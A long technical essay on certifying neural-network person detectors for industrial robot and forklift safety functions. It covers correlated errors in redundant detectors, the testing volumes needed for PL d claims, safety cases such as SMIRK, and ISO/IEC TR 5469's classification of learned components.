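The voting rule determines whether adding a second network reduces misses or increases them. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes three rules for combining detectors. The affirmative rule accepts an object that any network reports, the consensus rule requires at least half of the networks to report it, and the unanimous rule requires all of them. For a protective stop, the affirmative rule gives the fewest misses but includes every network's false alarms. Under the unanimous rule, a person goes undetected if either of two networks misses them, so two networks that each miss one person in 1,000 could miss up to two in 1,000 when combined.

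No voting rule can recover a person whom every network has missed. Nagao and Machida use this fact to bound what voting can achieve. In one example, two networks examine a picture of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. Depending on the rule, the pair gets between one third and two thirds of the objects right. A wide gap between these bounds means that the networks make different mistakes, so voting can help.

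Suppose two networks each miss one person in 1,000 and either can stop the arm. If their misses are independent, the probability that both miss the same person is p², or one in a million. Now suppose that a share β of each network's misses has a cause that defeats both, such as a posture missing from everybody's training data. The probability becomes

P = βp + (1 − β)²p²

If a tenth of misses are shared, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than a hundredth of that, so the pair misses about one person in 10,000. Even if only 2% were shared, as ISO 13849-1 assumes for well-separated hardware channels, the pair would miss one person in 48,000.

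A third network would not reduce the shared failures. If the common cause defeats all three, they still miss one in 10,000 together. Better networks reduce these failures only in proportion to p, because the first term depends on p and not on its square.

Researchers often report a correlation instead of a shared cause. The Pearson correlation ρ is 0 for errors that are unrelated and 1 for errors that always coincide. For two networks with the same miss rate,

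P = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured this correlation for networks with increasingly different training data, architectures and starting weights. Even between the most diverse networks, it was close to 0.60. The table shows what that value and the other assumptions would mean in the example cell.

| Detectors, any of which can stop the arm | Share of people missed by all | Time between such misses | Compared with the PL d limit |
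|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 in 1,000 | 50 hours | 20,000 times |
| Two, correlation 0.60 | 1 in 1,670 | 83 hours | 12,000 times |
| Two, a tenth of misses shared | 1 in 10,000 | 500 hours | 2,000 times |
| Two, independent | 1 in 1 million | 50,000 hours | 20 times |
| Three, independent | 1 in 1 billion | 50 million hours | within the limit |

At a correlation of 0.60, the second network prevents only 40% of the misses. Even two fully independent networks would not reach PL d in this cell.

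The correlation of 0.60 is only a rough guide to person detectors, because Gottschalk and colleagues measured it on networks that sort small pictures, such as handwritten characters, into categories. Those networks err fairly often, and the figure may not hold for networks that err once in 1,000 times. Their attempts to lower the correlation are probably more instructive. A special training objective brought the average correlation down to zero but made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, to imitate different sensors, worked better, though the combined networks still fell well short of what independent networks would have achieved.

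Work in other fields gives little reason to expect separately developed models to fail independently. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that models with similar architectures tend to make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate language models share more of their errors. If the same is true of person detectors, pairing the two most accurate products on the market would give less diversity than a designer might hope.

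Conventional software has the problem too. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and a million random test inputs. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group of three with majority voting failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged less than one failure. Ron and colleagues still consider the method useful because voting removed two thirds of the failures and thousands of groups had none. They traced many of the joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Similarly, some images are hard for any person detector, such as one in which a box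 hides most of the person.

A designer can test for independence instead of assuming it. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) does this for driverless freight trains. The system's two channels have different cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, and no link between them, but this separation supports independence only for the hardware. To test the perception software, the method runs both channels on the same sequence of images and uses a chi-squared test to check whether their results are statistically related. This test needs many images when misses are rare. With the example figures and a tenth of misses shared, 10,000 images would contain on average about ten misses for each network and one joint miss. More than a third of such tests would contain no joint miss.

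The most promising sensor to pair with a neural network is one that works on a different principle. Bending over hardly affects whether a laser scanner detects a person, and a camera may clearly show a hand above the scanner's plane. A stack of crates can still hide a person from both sensors.

Fraunhofer IKS adds conventional motion detection to its PROTECT cell to find people who are partly hidden or who look unfamiliar to the network, for example because they are wearing protective gear. Since carts also move, any such system needs a rule for movement that the network has not identified. If the arm stops for any movement not from a recognised cart, it also stops for a worker the network has missed, at least until the worker stands still. But if the network labels the worker as a cart, the system ignores the movement, and the network has in effect muted the motion detector.

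### Whether AI belongs in the safety channel

Knut Sandven, chief executive of the Norwegian sensor maker Sonair, advises designers to keep the certified safety channel independent of AI perception, so that an AI error cannot disable it. He also says that redundancy comes from diversity, not from more of the same sensor, which fits the measurements of correlated errors. Sonair's ultrasonic sensor has received SIL 2 and PL d certification, according to Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*. Sandven argues there that sound suits a safety function because it travels at a known speed, and an echo either returns within a set time or does not. Engineers can therefore calculate the sensor's longest response time, and certification depends on the worst case, not on average performance. Sonair sells the kind of channel he recommends, but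 its sensor does address a common complaint about simple devices. It covers a volume instead of a plane, so it can detect a crouching worker's head and torso as well as the legs.

Michael Bearman goes further in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, arguing that AI may choose a robot's route and learn from repeated trips but must not decide whether the robot stops before reaching a worker. Bearman argues that nobody fully understands how a learned system will behave in every situation, and that warehouses are full of unusual ones, with blind corners, misplaced ladders and changing light. When such a system makes a mistake, people may be unable to explain it afterwards. Bearman therefore wants the stop to follow defined logic that people can verify, and to work even when the AI has misread the scene.

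Defined logic can also miss hazards. Bearman recalls a 2018 accident at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey, where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers were taken to hospital. The robot did what its designers intended, but the safety system did not allow for what the robot was carrying. Bearman concludes that operators must assess the risks of each site before installing robots. The accident also illustrates that verifying a system against its specification does not protect against hazards the specification leaves out.

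The case for AI starts from the fact that a laser scanner cannot do the task, and does not require a network to be as dependable as a scanner. Even a perfectly reliable ultrasonic sensor would receive echoes from the trailer walls and the pallets, and could not tell them from a worker. In the PROTECT cell, a simple sensor would slow or stop the arm for every cart, and needless stops tempt people to defeat the device. NVIDIA adds that external cameras can cover places a robot's own sensors cannot reach.

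The strength of this case depends on the alternative. If a warehouse would otherwise mute its forklifts' protection without checking for people, cameras that find almost everyone make the trailer safer. If the forklift would otherwise creep through the trailer with its protection on, the cameras let it move faster but add a hazard. NVIDIA says forklifts now creep and stop, so its concept has to be compared with that slower, safer practice.

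The two camps agree on more than Bearman's title suggests. NVIDIA keeps the forklift's conventional sensors and runs its decision logic on separate hardware, and Fraunhofer IKS adds a detector without AI. Sandven and Bearman both accept AI for tasks other than protection, and neither of their arguments rules out a network that can only add stops. The camps disagree about whether a network's failure to find anyone may allow a movement that a simple sensor would have prevented. Bearman would object however low the miss rate was, because he asks for known behaviour in every situation and a rate describes only how often the behaviour is wrong. Accepting the trailer concept means accepting a statistical claim instead, that the network overlooks people in that loading bay rarely enough. If two people an hour walked in while the forklift was muted, and the function had to meet PL d, the network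 would have to miss fewer than one in two million of them.

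## How much testing a claimed failure rate needs

A manufacturer that wants PL d for the example cell has to claim fewer than 5 misses in 100 million entries. The simplest way to support this claim is a test in which many people walk in and the detector misses none of them. The number of people needed is so large that developers look for substitutes, such as counting camera frames instead of people, simulating the people or relying on earlier evidence. Only some of these substitutes actually reduce the amount of testing needed.

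### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a detector misses each person with probability p, independently of everyone else. It then detects n people in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Even a poor detector can be lucky for a while, so testers ask for a run so long that a detector at the limit would complete it only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is almost exactly −3, and for small p the denominator is very close to −p, so

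n ≈ 3/p

| Claimed miss rate | Entries without a miss | Time in the example cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 150 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1.7 years |
| 5 in 10 million (limit for PL b) | 6 million | 34 years |
| 5 in 100 million (limit for PL d) | 60 million | 342 years |

The last row amounts to 3 million hours. A cell with fewer entries per hour would need just as long, because the limit for PL d is a rate per hour. With 2 entries an hour instead of 20, 6 million entries would be enough, but collecting them would still take 3 million hours.

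Testers call the result 95% confidence, which means that software worse than the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). It does not mean that software that has passed is 95% likely to meet the limit.

A detector that only just meets the limit will nearly always fail the test, and one ten times better will pass about three times in four. If a single miss occurs, the tester needs about 95 million entries in total to make the same claim. The test exposes poor detectors much faster. The one in the example cell, for instance, misses somebody every 50 hours on average.

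### A limit known since 1993

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the classic calculation at NASA for a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, concluded that testing, debugging records and good engineering practice, even together, could not validate such low failure rates for complex software. One of their examples was a processor for urban trains that had to fail less than once in a trillion hours.

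According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly for SIL 4, although according to another part such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Braband and Schäbe give 3 million failure-free hours as the minimum for accepting a SIL 1 system on its record in use, and 300 million for SIL 4. At the highest failure rate each level allows, the 3/p rule gives the same figure for SIL 4 but only 300,000 hours for SIL 1, a tenth of theirs.

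The limit for PL d allows a failure rate about 10,000 times higher than the one in Butler and Finelli's example. A thousand identical cells running day and night would accumulate 3 million hours in about four months, if an assessor agreed to treat them as a single system.

Butler and Finelli also allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs, because testers can run them faster than real time. At one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, 16 days of testing would be enough. They warned that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone must also check every answer. Nuclear protection systems are close to this exception. One protection subsystem at the Sizewell B power station in England had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, and Salako and Zhao estimated that 99% confidence would take between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands.

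Tests on recordings can also skip the time between demands in a robot cell. If a five-second entry is recorded as 50 images and a computer can process 100 images a second, it can process the entry in half a second. A hundred such computers would finish 60 million entries in less than four days. The difficulty is obtaining 60 million recordings of different entries and establishing who was in each one.

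### Demands, not frames

Each camera in the example cell delivers 36,000 frames an hour, so a supplier could report 60 million frames without an error after ten weeks. Most of those frames would show an empty floor, and the rest would come in runs of nearly identical pictures. Only about 33,000 people would have walked in during the ten weeks, which is enough to support a miss rate of one in 11,000. That rate is 1,800 times the limit for PL d.

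Survey statisticians have a formula for such runs. If each entry supplies m images, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two images of the same entry, then n images are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 50 images per entry and a correlation of 0.9, the 50 images are worth 1.1.

The counts can diverge widely, as they do for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) verified its detector on 208,884 images, of which 202,712 show a person. Those images come from 1,848 simulated walks by three human figures, each in 616 combinations of speed, direction and starting point. If the detector had made no mistakes, counting images would appear to support a miss rate of one in 68,000, but counting walks would support only about one in 600. Testing on three figures gives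 almost no evidence about a fourth, because a detector that failed on 63% of all human figures would still have a 5% chance of coping with all three.

### When one miss makes the next more likely

Counting entries instead of frames does not make the observations independent, because thirty workers could produce all 60 million entries. Even if the detector regularly misses none of the thirty, it might still regularly miss almost one person in ten in the wider population. The evidence therefore holds for that workforce only until someone new joins it.

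Salako and Zhao describe such dependence with a second number, λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. Software that fails with probability x on each demand then survives n tests with probability

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

When x is small, 95% confidence requires roughly 3 / ((1 − λ)x) tests. If nine misses in ten were followed by another miss, the example cell would need 600 million entries instead of 60 million. When λ = 1, the software either fails every test or passes every test. If its failure probability is one in 10,000, it passes any number of tests with probability 0.9999, so running more tests provides no further evidence.

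An assessor rarely knows λ. Salako and Zhao considered assessors who thought it 5% likely that successes and failures tended to cluster, and 5% likely that they tended to alternate. They calculated the lowest confidence in the claimed failure rate consistent with those doubts. As failure-free tests accumulated, this confidence rose to a peak and then fell towards zero. It fell because imperfect software should eventually fail if its tests are independent, so a longer run of successes increasingly suggests that the tests cannot reveal failures.

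They say this might happen because the tests are easier than real use or because the testers have a faulty record of the right answers. The second problem can affect a person detector if labellers use a similar network to help label the test images, since they may then overlook the same people the detector missed.

### Tests that resemble the work

The test must also include each kind of demand in the same proportion as in real operation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) requires the probability of generating a test case to equal the probability of that case in real operation.

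Small changes in this mix can change the result a lot. SMIRK's detector missed the person in 0.18% of the verification images taken within 50 metres. It missed 16% of people who were partly hidden, but they appeared in only 1,031 images, or 0.5% of the set. If crates partly hid people in a tenth of the images from a factory camera, a detector with the same 16% miss rate for such images would miss at least 1.6% overall.

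Littlewood and Strigini therefore treat reliability as a property of a product in a particular environment. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another. So the assessor has to compare the lighting, clothing, floor layout and work across the thousand cells before adding up their hours.

### A retrained network or a moved camera

The 60 million entries support a claim only about the version of the network that processed them. If the manufacturer retrains the network every three months, one cell collects about 44,000 entries between versions, enough to support a claimed miss rate of one in 15,000.

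Recordings of earlier tests can keep some of this evidence usable after the network changes. The team can run the new network on the old images and count again, provided nobody has used those images for training or for choosing between versions. If a developer checks which entries the old network missed and retrains until the new one detects them, the recordings become training material and the team needs a fresh test.

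Moving a camera is worse in this respect. If an installer raises it from three metres to five, people look smaller and appear from a steeper angle, so the same network receives different demands. No existing recording shows what the camera will now see.

Conventional software has an older version of the retraining problem. Programmers correct a fault and hope to credit the new version with both the earlier test record and the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first correction and on 0.08% after the sixth. They extrapolated that trend and calculated that the program would need 23 corrections to reach the aircraft-level target, and that the last fault alone would take 340,000 years of testing to appear. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the mean time to the next failure grew 3.6-fold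 while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad correction can do. The only way they see to become confident in a correction is to run the software for a long time without a failure.

### Starting from prior evidence

The 3/p rule ignores everything an assessor knew before the test. In Bayesian inference, the assessor uses that knowledge to state how likely various failure rates are, then updates these probabilities as results arrive. An optimistic starting estimate can, however, produce an optimistic answer. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced a cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies and calculates the worst result consistent with them.

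A more cautious assessor needs more testing to support the same claim. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider a claim that software has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands. An assessor who starts by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure. A more cautious assessor, who commits to that same starting belief only over three broad ranges, needs between 39,000 and 47,000. After one failure, the first assessor needs 9,229 demands and the cautious one between 52,000 and 63,000, assuming that correcting the fault has not made the software more reliable.

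Savings come from strong evidence gathered earlier. Suppose an assessor of the example cell is 90% confident in advance that the detector misses at most 5 people in a billion, ten times better than the limit, and has no view about the other 10%. In the worst case, a good detector misses exactly 5 in a billion and a bad one is only just over the limit of 5 in 100 million. After n entries without a miss, the odds in favour of the good detector are

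9 × e^(0.000000045 × n)

The odds reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after about 17 million entries, which would take 95 years instead of 342. An assessor who started out 50% confident would need 65 million entries, slightly more than under the simple rule, and one who started out 95% confident would need none.

The result therefore depends mostly on where the 90% came from. For conventional software, an assessor may believe that a rigorous process has left no faults. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) builds a theory of certification on that belief, multiplying the probability that the software has a fault by the probability that faulty software fails. This theory does not help with a person detector, because its developers already know that it makes errors. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that at very high reliability the starting beliefs strongly influence the answer, and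 that someone still has to identify when such beliefs are justified.

### Simulated people

A simulator can produce demands at almost any rate, label them perfectly and place people in positions that would be too dangerous for volunteers. Borg and colleagues generated 4,928 pedestrian scenarios for SMIRK by combining eight human figures with systematic changes in speed, angle and distance. A computer cluster could generate 60 million in the same way.

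Those 60 million would not be independent samples of reality. In SMIRK's scenarios, almost nothing varied except what the scripts changed and the clouds moving across the sky. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and nothing unexpected appeared in the background. Borg and colleagues had to add cylinders to the training images so that the network would learn to tell people from simple shapes. If the catalogue of figures contains nobody in a fire protection suit, the simulation cannot measure the miss rate for such people, however long it runs.

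A developer can check a simulator by staging the same entries in a real cell and comparing the results. But 3,000 real entries would probably reveal only differences that affect at least one entry in 1,000, and the claim for PL d concerns events 20,000 times rarer than that. Simulation is therefore more convincing for finding failures than as a source of failure-free demands.

### Testing the hard cases

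If misses are concentrated in a few recognisable situations, testers can concentrate on those situations, as the Fraunhofer researchers did in their test set.

Testing hard cases can also reduce the number of tests needed to support a numerical claim. Suppose again that one entry in 200 is by a person carrying a large box, and that the detector never misses anybody else. To keep the overall rate below 5 in 100 million, the detector may miss up to one box carrier in 100,000. Demonstrating that takes 300,000 entries with boxes instead of 60 million entries of every kind. At one every 30 seconds, a team could stage them in a little over 300 eight-hour days, varying the people, boxes and lighting as much as possible.

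Both assumptions need support. If one entry in 50 involves a box, the real miss rate is four times the calculated one. Showing by testing that the detector practically never misses people without boxes would take the 60 million entries the team had hoped to avoid. The team could argue instead from how the detector works, but nobody can yet explain a neural network's behaviour well enough to rule out another group of people it misses.

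### A narrower task

A designer can also restrict the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it may operate. SMIRK's domain is extremely narrow. The car drives at up to 70 kilometres per hour on a single-lane country road, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line at constant speed.

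A factory can enforce some restrictions of this kind more easily than a road authority can. It can hold the lighting constant, require high-visibility vests, and keep crates out of the camera's view. These restrictions leave 3/p unchanged, but they make it easier to match test conditions to working conditions and remove situations in which the detector performs badly. Each restriction then becomes a safety condition, so something has to stop the arm when a lamp fails or a visitor arrives without a vest.

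Restricting access reduces the amount of testing needed. If a locked gate cut entries from 20 an hour to one a day, the detector could miss one person in about 42,000 and still stay within the hourly limit for PL d. The team could demonstrate this with 125,000 staged entries. This case is much like Butler and Finelli's exception for rarely used systems.

### Shadow operation beside a certified sensor

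In shadow operation, the network runs in a working cell and records its output without controlling anything. A certified laser scanner stops the arm, so a miss by the network harms nobody. Staff examine the images whenever the scanner detects something and the network reports nobody. The images show the people, clothes and boxes of real work. Unlike simulation, shadow operation can add genuine demands to the count, and a thousand cells could supply the 60 million demands in four months.

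The scanner cannot reveal the network's misses in the scanner's own blind spots, such as behind crates or above its plane. It also reacts to carts, so 20 carts an hour with nobody beside them would give staff 20 disagreements an hour to examine. A second network could sort these automatically, but it might overlook the same people as the first. Workers who know that the scanner stops the arm at a certain line may also walk differently once it no longer does, and the recorded entries would then not match how people move in operation.

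### Joining the evidence in a safety case

None of these methods alone reaches the target for the example cell, so a manufacturer would have to combine them. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides a claim about the whole system into smaller claims until each is specific enough for a test result or document to support it.

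AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety argument that covers a learned component. Developers first decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the component must meet. They turn these into measurable requirements for the model, derive requirements for the data, train the model, verify it on data not used in training, and test it inside the complete system. Each of the six stages ends with its own argument, and together they produce 34 documents, data sets and other items of evidence.

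Borg and colleagues applied the whole method to SMIRK and published the result, including the code and 185 gigabytes of data. They believe they were the first to do so independently of its authors. In SMIRK, a radar first finds an object that the car will reach within four seconds. A YOLO network then decides whether the camera image shows a pedestrian there. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects objects that look unlike the training data, so the car does not brake for something such as a traffic cone.

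They split the data by human figure instead of by image. Three figures appeared in the development data, two others in the internal tests and the remaining three in the final verification, so the network could not pass by recognizing a figure it had been trained on. The table gives the verification results.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images within 50 m in which it misses the person | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
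| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Runs of five images within 80 m with two or more misses | 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector met the limit for false detections only with the anomaly detector added, but this multiplied the misses within 50 metres by about 18. Over all distances, 92% of the additional misses were of one figure, the male construction worker. The development data contained only people in casual and business clothes, so the anomaly detector probably treated work clothes as unfamiliar and would do the same with factory staff who wear them.

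Borg and colleagues concluded that the component met every requirement. But their specification required that 99% of five-image runs contain no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail, and they applied a limit of 3% in the test report. The complete system failed 2.3% of runs, so it passes only under the 3% limit. Outsiders can find this discrepancy because Borg and colleagues published everything, and allowing such checks is one of the main benefits of writing a safety case.

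The limits are the weakest part of the argument. The 93% accuracy requirement reuses an example from the AMLAS guidance, and the 7% limit for misses was inspired by earlier research. Neither was derived from a tolerable number of deaths. Borg and colleagues could accept high limits partly because a driver remains responsible and can brake, but nobody in the example cell has that role. In the complete simulation, the system braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and in 25 more with small random changes, though the car still hit the pedestrian in two of the first 25. Even if the 50 runs were independent, the absence of misses would support only a claim that the miss rate is below about 6%.

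### Face recognition at a machine gate

A more recent bachelor's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product* (Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, 2026), applied similar ideas to industrial machinery. Working with RISE, the Swedish research institute behind SMIRK, the students designed a camera system that recognises authorised workers, unlocks a gate and switches the rotating machine behind it to a low-energy mode. The dangerous error is admitting an unauthorised person. The students derived the safety functions from ISO 12100 and ISO 13849-1, and took the data requirements and the form of the safety argument from ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI in road vehicles.

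The dataset had 1,800 images in four classes: 650 each of two people, 200 of a third, and 300 labelled "unknown". About 180 images were used for testing. The best version of the network classified 97.6% correctly, averaged over five training runs.

This figure shows that a small network can tell three familiar people apart in a familiar setting. The project also shows that two students can keep the records a safety argument needs, including a checksum for every image and a link from each hazard to a requirement. The gate stays locked unless the network's score for an authorised person is at least 0.95.

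The accuracy figure does little to measure how reliably the gate would keep strangers out. It counts confusing one authorised worker with another as an error, although the gate should open for either, and it gives no extra weight to admitting an outsider. According to the thesis, the "unknown" images consist of background, objects and noise, and do not represent the variety of visitors, children and contractors who might approach a real gate. A network of this type can only choose among the classes it was trained on, so it may give a stranger a high score for looking somewhat like an authorised worker. All the test images came from the same collection as the training images, and Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson warn that this probably inflates the result.

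Retraining the network for longer, with other changes to the procedure, raised one version's accuracy on greyscale images from 76% to 97.6% but lowered another's accuracy on images that were both greyscale and cropped to the face from 89% to 86%. An assessor could not have applied the earlier result to the retrained network in either case.

The target in the thesis is to admit at most 1% of unauthorised people. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating this takes about 300 attempts by different strangers with no wrong admissions. A tenth of the "unknown" images is about 30, and even zero errors on those would support only a rate below about 10%. At ten uses a year, the thesis equates the 1% target with one wrong admission in ten years. That is 1.1 per 100,000 hours, which is within the band for PL a, although the thesis assigns PL c to the identification function.

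## How the functional safety standards classify learned components

A manufacturer with test results and a safety case also needs a standard that an assessor can apply to them. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) found guidelines and a specification under development, but no finished standard for building AI into safety-critical systems.

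IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1 are standards, which set requirements that a product must meet to conform. Technical reports provide information but set no requirements. Technical specifications can set requirements, but ISO and IEC use them for subjects where methods or opinions are still developing. Drafts can change before publication, so a manufacturer can prepare for one but cannot yet claim conformity.

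### One entry on AI in the 2010 edition

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the current (2010) edition of IEC 61508, rates design techniques for each SIL. Its software architecture table lists artificial intelligence used for fault correction, with no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and a rating of "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. PL d corresponds to SIL 2, so the entry might seem to rule out the neural detector in the example cell.

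The entry covers only AI used to predict or correct faults in the system itself. It belongs to a group of techniques for coping with faults while a system is running, such as error-detecting codes and returning to an earlier valid state. The next entry, dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges its own software after a failure, has the same ratings. A person detector neither predicts or corrects system faults nor rearranges software. A designer may also still use a technique rated "not recommended" after justifying it and getting the assessor's agreement.

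People probably came to read the entry as a ban because the 2010 edition contains so little else on AI. Anyone who searches it for a position on neural networks finds "artificial intelligence" next to "not recommended", and people easily leave out the words "fault correction" when they repeat this. André Steimers and Thomas Bömer of IFA describe the standard more accurately in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article for KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardization. They find no usable information on AI in the standard.

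The absence of a ban does little to help manufacturers, because the 2010 edition applies to all software in a safety function. Its development process starts from a written specification, which nobody can supply for a person detector.

### Sorting AI by its influence and by the methods available

ISO and IEC addressed this gap in 2024 with the technical report TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools for developing safety functions. It sets no requirements and presents its classification scheme as an example.

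One of the scheme's two scales, the usage level, describes how much the AI influences the safety function. The robot-cell examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the report.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, able to make automatic decisions | A network whose output stops the arm |
| A2 | Part of the system, but unable to make automatic decisions | A learned monitor that reports a dirty lens |
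| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | A tool that writes code for the stop logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions by the function | A tool that suggests tests |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect influence on it | A network that slows the arm so that a scanner has to stop it less often |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no influence on it | A network that counts finished parts on a separate computer |

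The technology class describes whether suitable methods exist for developing and checking the AI. Existing functional safety standards are sufficient for class I. Class II needs additional methods, which developers can identify. For class III, neither the existing standards nor any known additional methods are sufficient.

A simple linear formula belongs to class I if an engineer chose its coefficients by hand. A formula with learned coefficients may also belong to class I if engineers can analyse and verify them afterwards. One component can contain parts of different classes. For example, TR 5469 classifies the C++ libraries that execute a neural network as class I and the deep learning model itself as more likely class II or III.

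Together, the two scales produce this grid:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

A model's training has to end during development at every level except D, where the model may keep learning while the machine is in service.

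### The example detector in the grid

The detector in the example cell is at level A1, because its output decides whether the arm stops. Its class is harder to determine and can differ between cells, even for the same network. To put it in class II, the manufacturer would need methods that together achieve the necessary risk reduction. At 20 entries an hour, showing PL d by testing alone would take 60 million entries without a miss, and the possible shortcuts rest on assumptions that are hard to support. The detector is therefore closer to class III. Behind a locked gate with one entry a day, 125,000 staged entries would be enough, and the manufacturer would have a much better argument for class II.

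A network that mutes the scanner is also at usage level A1, because it controls when the scanner can protect anyone. A network that can only add stops to those of a complete scanner fits level C, which includes AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure is not critical. A network that slows the arm so that the scanner has to stop it less often also fits level C, because TR 5469 gives a change in the demand rate on a safety system as an example of indirect influence. If the designer then shrinks the scanner's zone to suit the slower arm, the network moves to A1.

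Read literally, the grid is too strict for some of these designs. It offers no adequate methods for a class III network at level C, even when a missed detection leaves the cell no more dangerous than it was before. Designers therefore have a strong incentive to argue that the network belongs at level D, where the class does not matter.

Flehmig and colleagues argue that level D applies in their design for refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. Two learned models estimate the size of a leak and forecast how the gas will spread, so that operators can act before the concentration becomes dangerous. A conventional emergency shutdown triggers automatically when hydrogen reaches the lowest concentration that can burn. Flehmig and colleagues reason that an AI fault might cause unnecessary action but could not stop the shutdown from working.

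The separation of the AI from the shutdown is sound, but the system is meant to make shutdowns rarer, and the technical report's example would put a system with that purpose at level C. A falsely reassuring forecast could also lead operators to wait, leaving more leaks for the shutdown to handle. The choice between C and D determines whether the designers have to find additional methods for the models or can rely on existing standards, so an assessor would need a clearer boundary than the example provides.

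### Three stages, each with its own criteria

For AI that existing standards do not cover, TR 5469 divides the work into three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and human expertise, and processing inputs to generate outputs. In a person detector, these correspond roughly to collecting images, training the network and running it in the cell. For each stage, developers define desirable properties, identify the topics that affect them, choose methods for each topic and set acceptance criteria.

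In the example cell, a desirable property of the data is that the images represent everyone who will enter. Posture is one relevant topic. A suitable method is to list combinations of posture, clothing and load and count the different people in each, with a minimum number as the criterion. For training, the developers might require repeated runs to produce networks with similarly low miss rates for every combination. For operation, they might require an answer within 0.1 seconds on the cell's computer.

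An overall argument then has to connect these criteria to a general principle for accepting risk. One such principle is that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Another, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. A manufacturer replacing a laser scanner with a neural detector would find GAMAB demanding, because the detector would have to protect people at least as well as the scanner does.

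The three stages organise the evidence well, but they leave out the hardest step in the argument, which is showing that the network misses fewer than 5 people in 100 million. A developer can meet every criterion for images, training and response time without showing this. SMIRK's limits had the same weakness.

TR 5469 reviews properties that developers should consider when they set such criteria, including the degree of automation, explainability, the complexity of the surroundings, resistance to attack and the maturity of the technology. It warns that a human supervisor can add risk, as when a driver who has not noticed black ice takes over from an automated car that seems needlessly cautious. It also warns that an AI system's explanation of its decision can be clear and coherent but still inaccurate or incomplete.

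Surroundings can change after training, a problem called data drift. For example, a detector trained on summer images could encounter workers in thick jackets by December. Even without drift, the output of a fixed network can look random because nobody can list everything it will encounter. According to the technical report, the result is "a new type of uncertainty beyond the scope of current functional safety assessments". The report mentions that engineers could treat the surroundings statistically, as they already treat random hardware failures, and calls this relatively novel. Braband and Schäbe's proposal to reserve part of the failure budget for AI errors follows that idea.

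### A class that depends on the state of the standards

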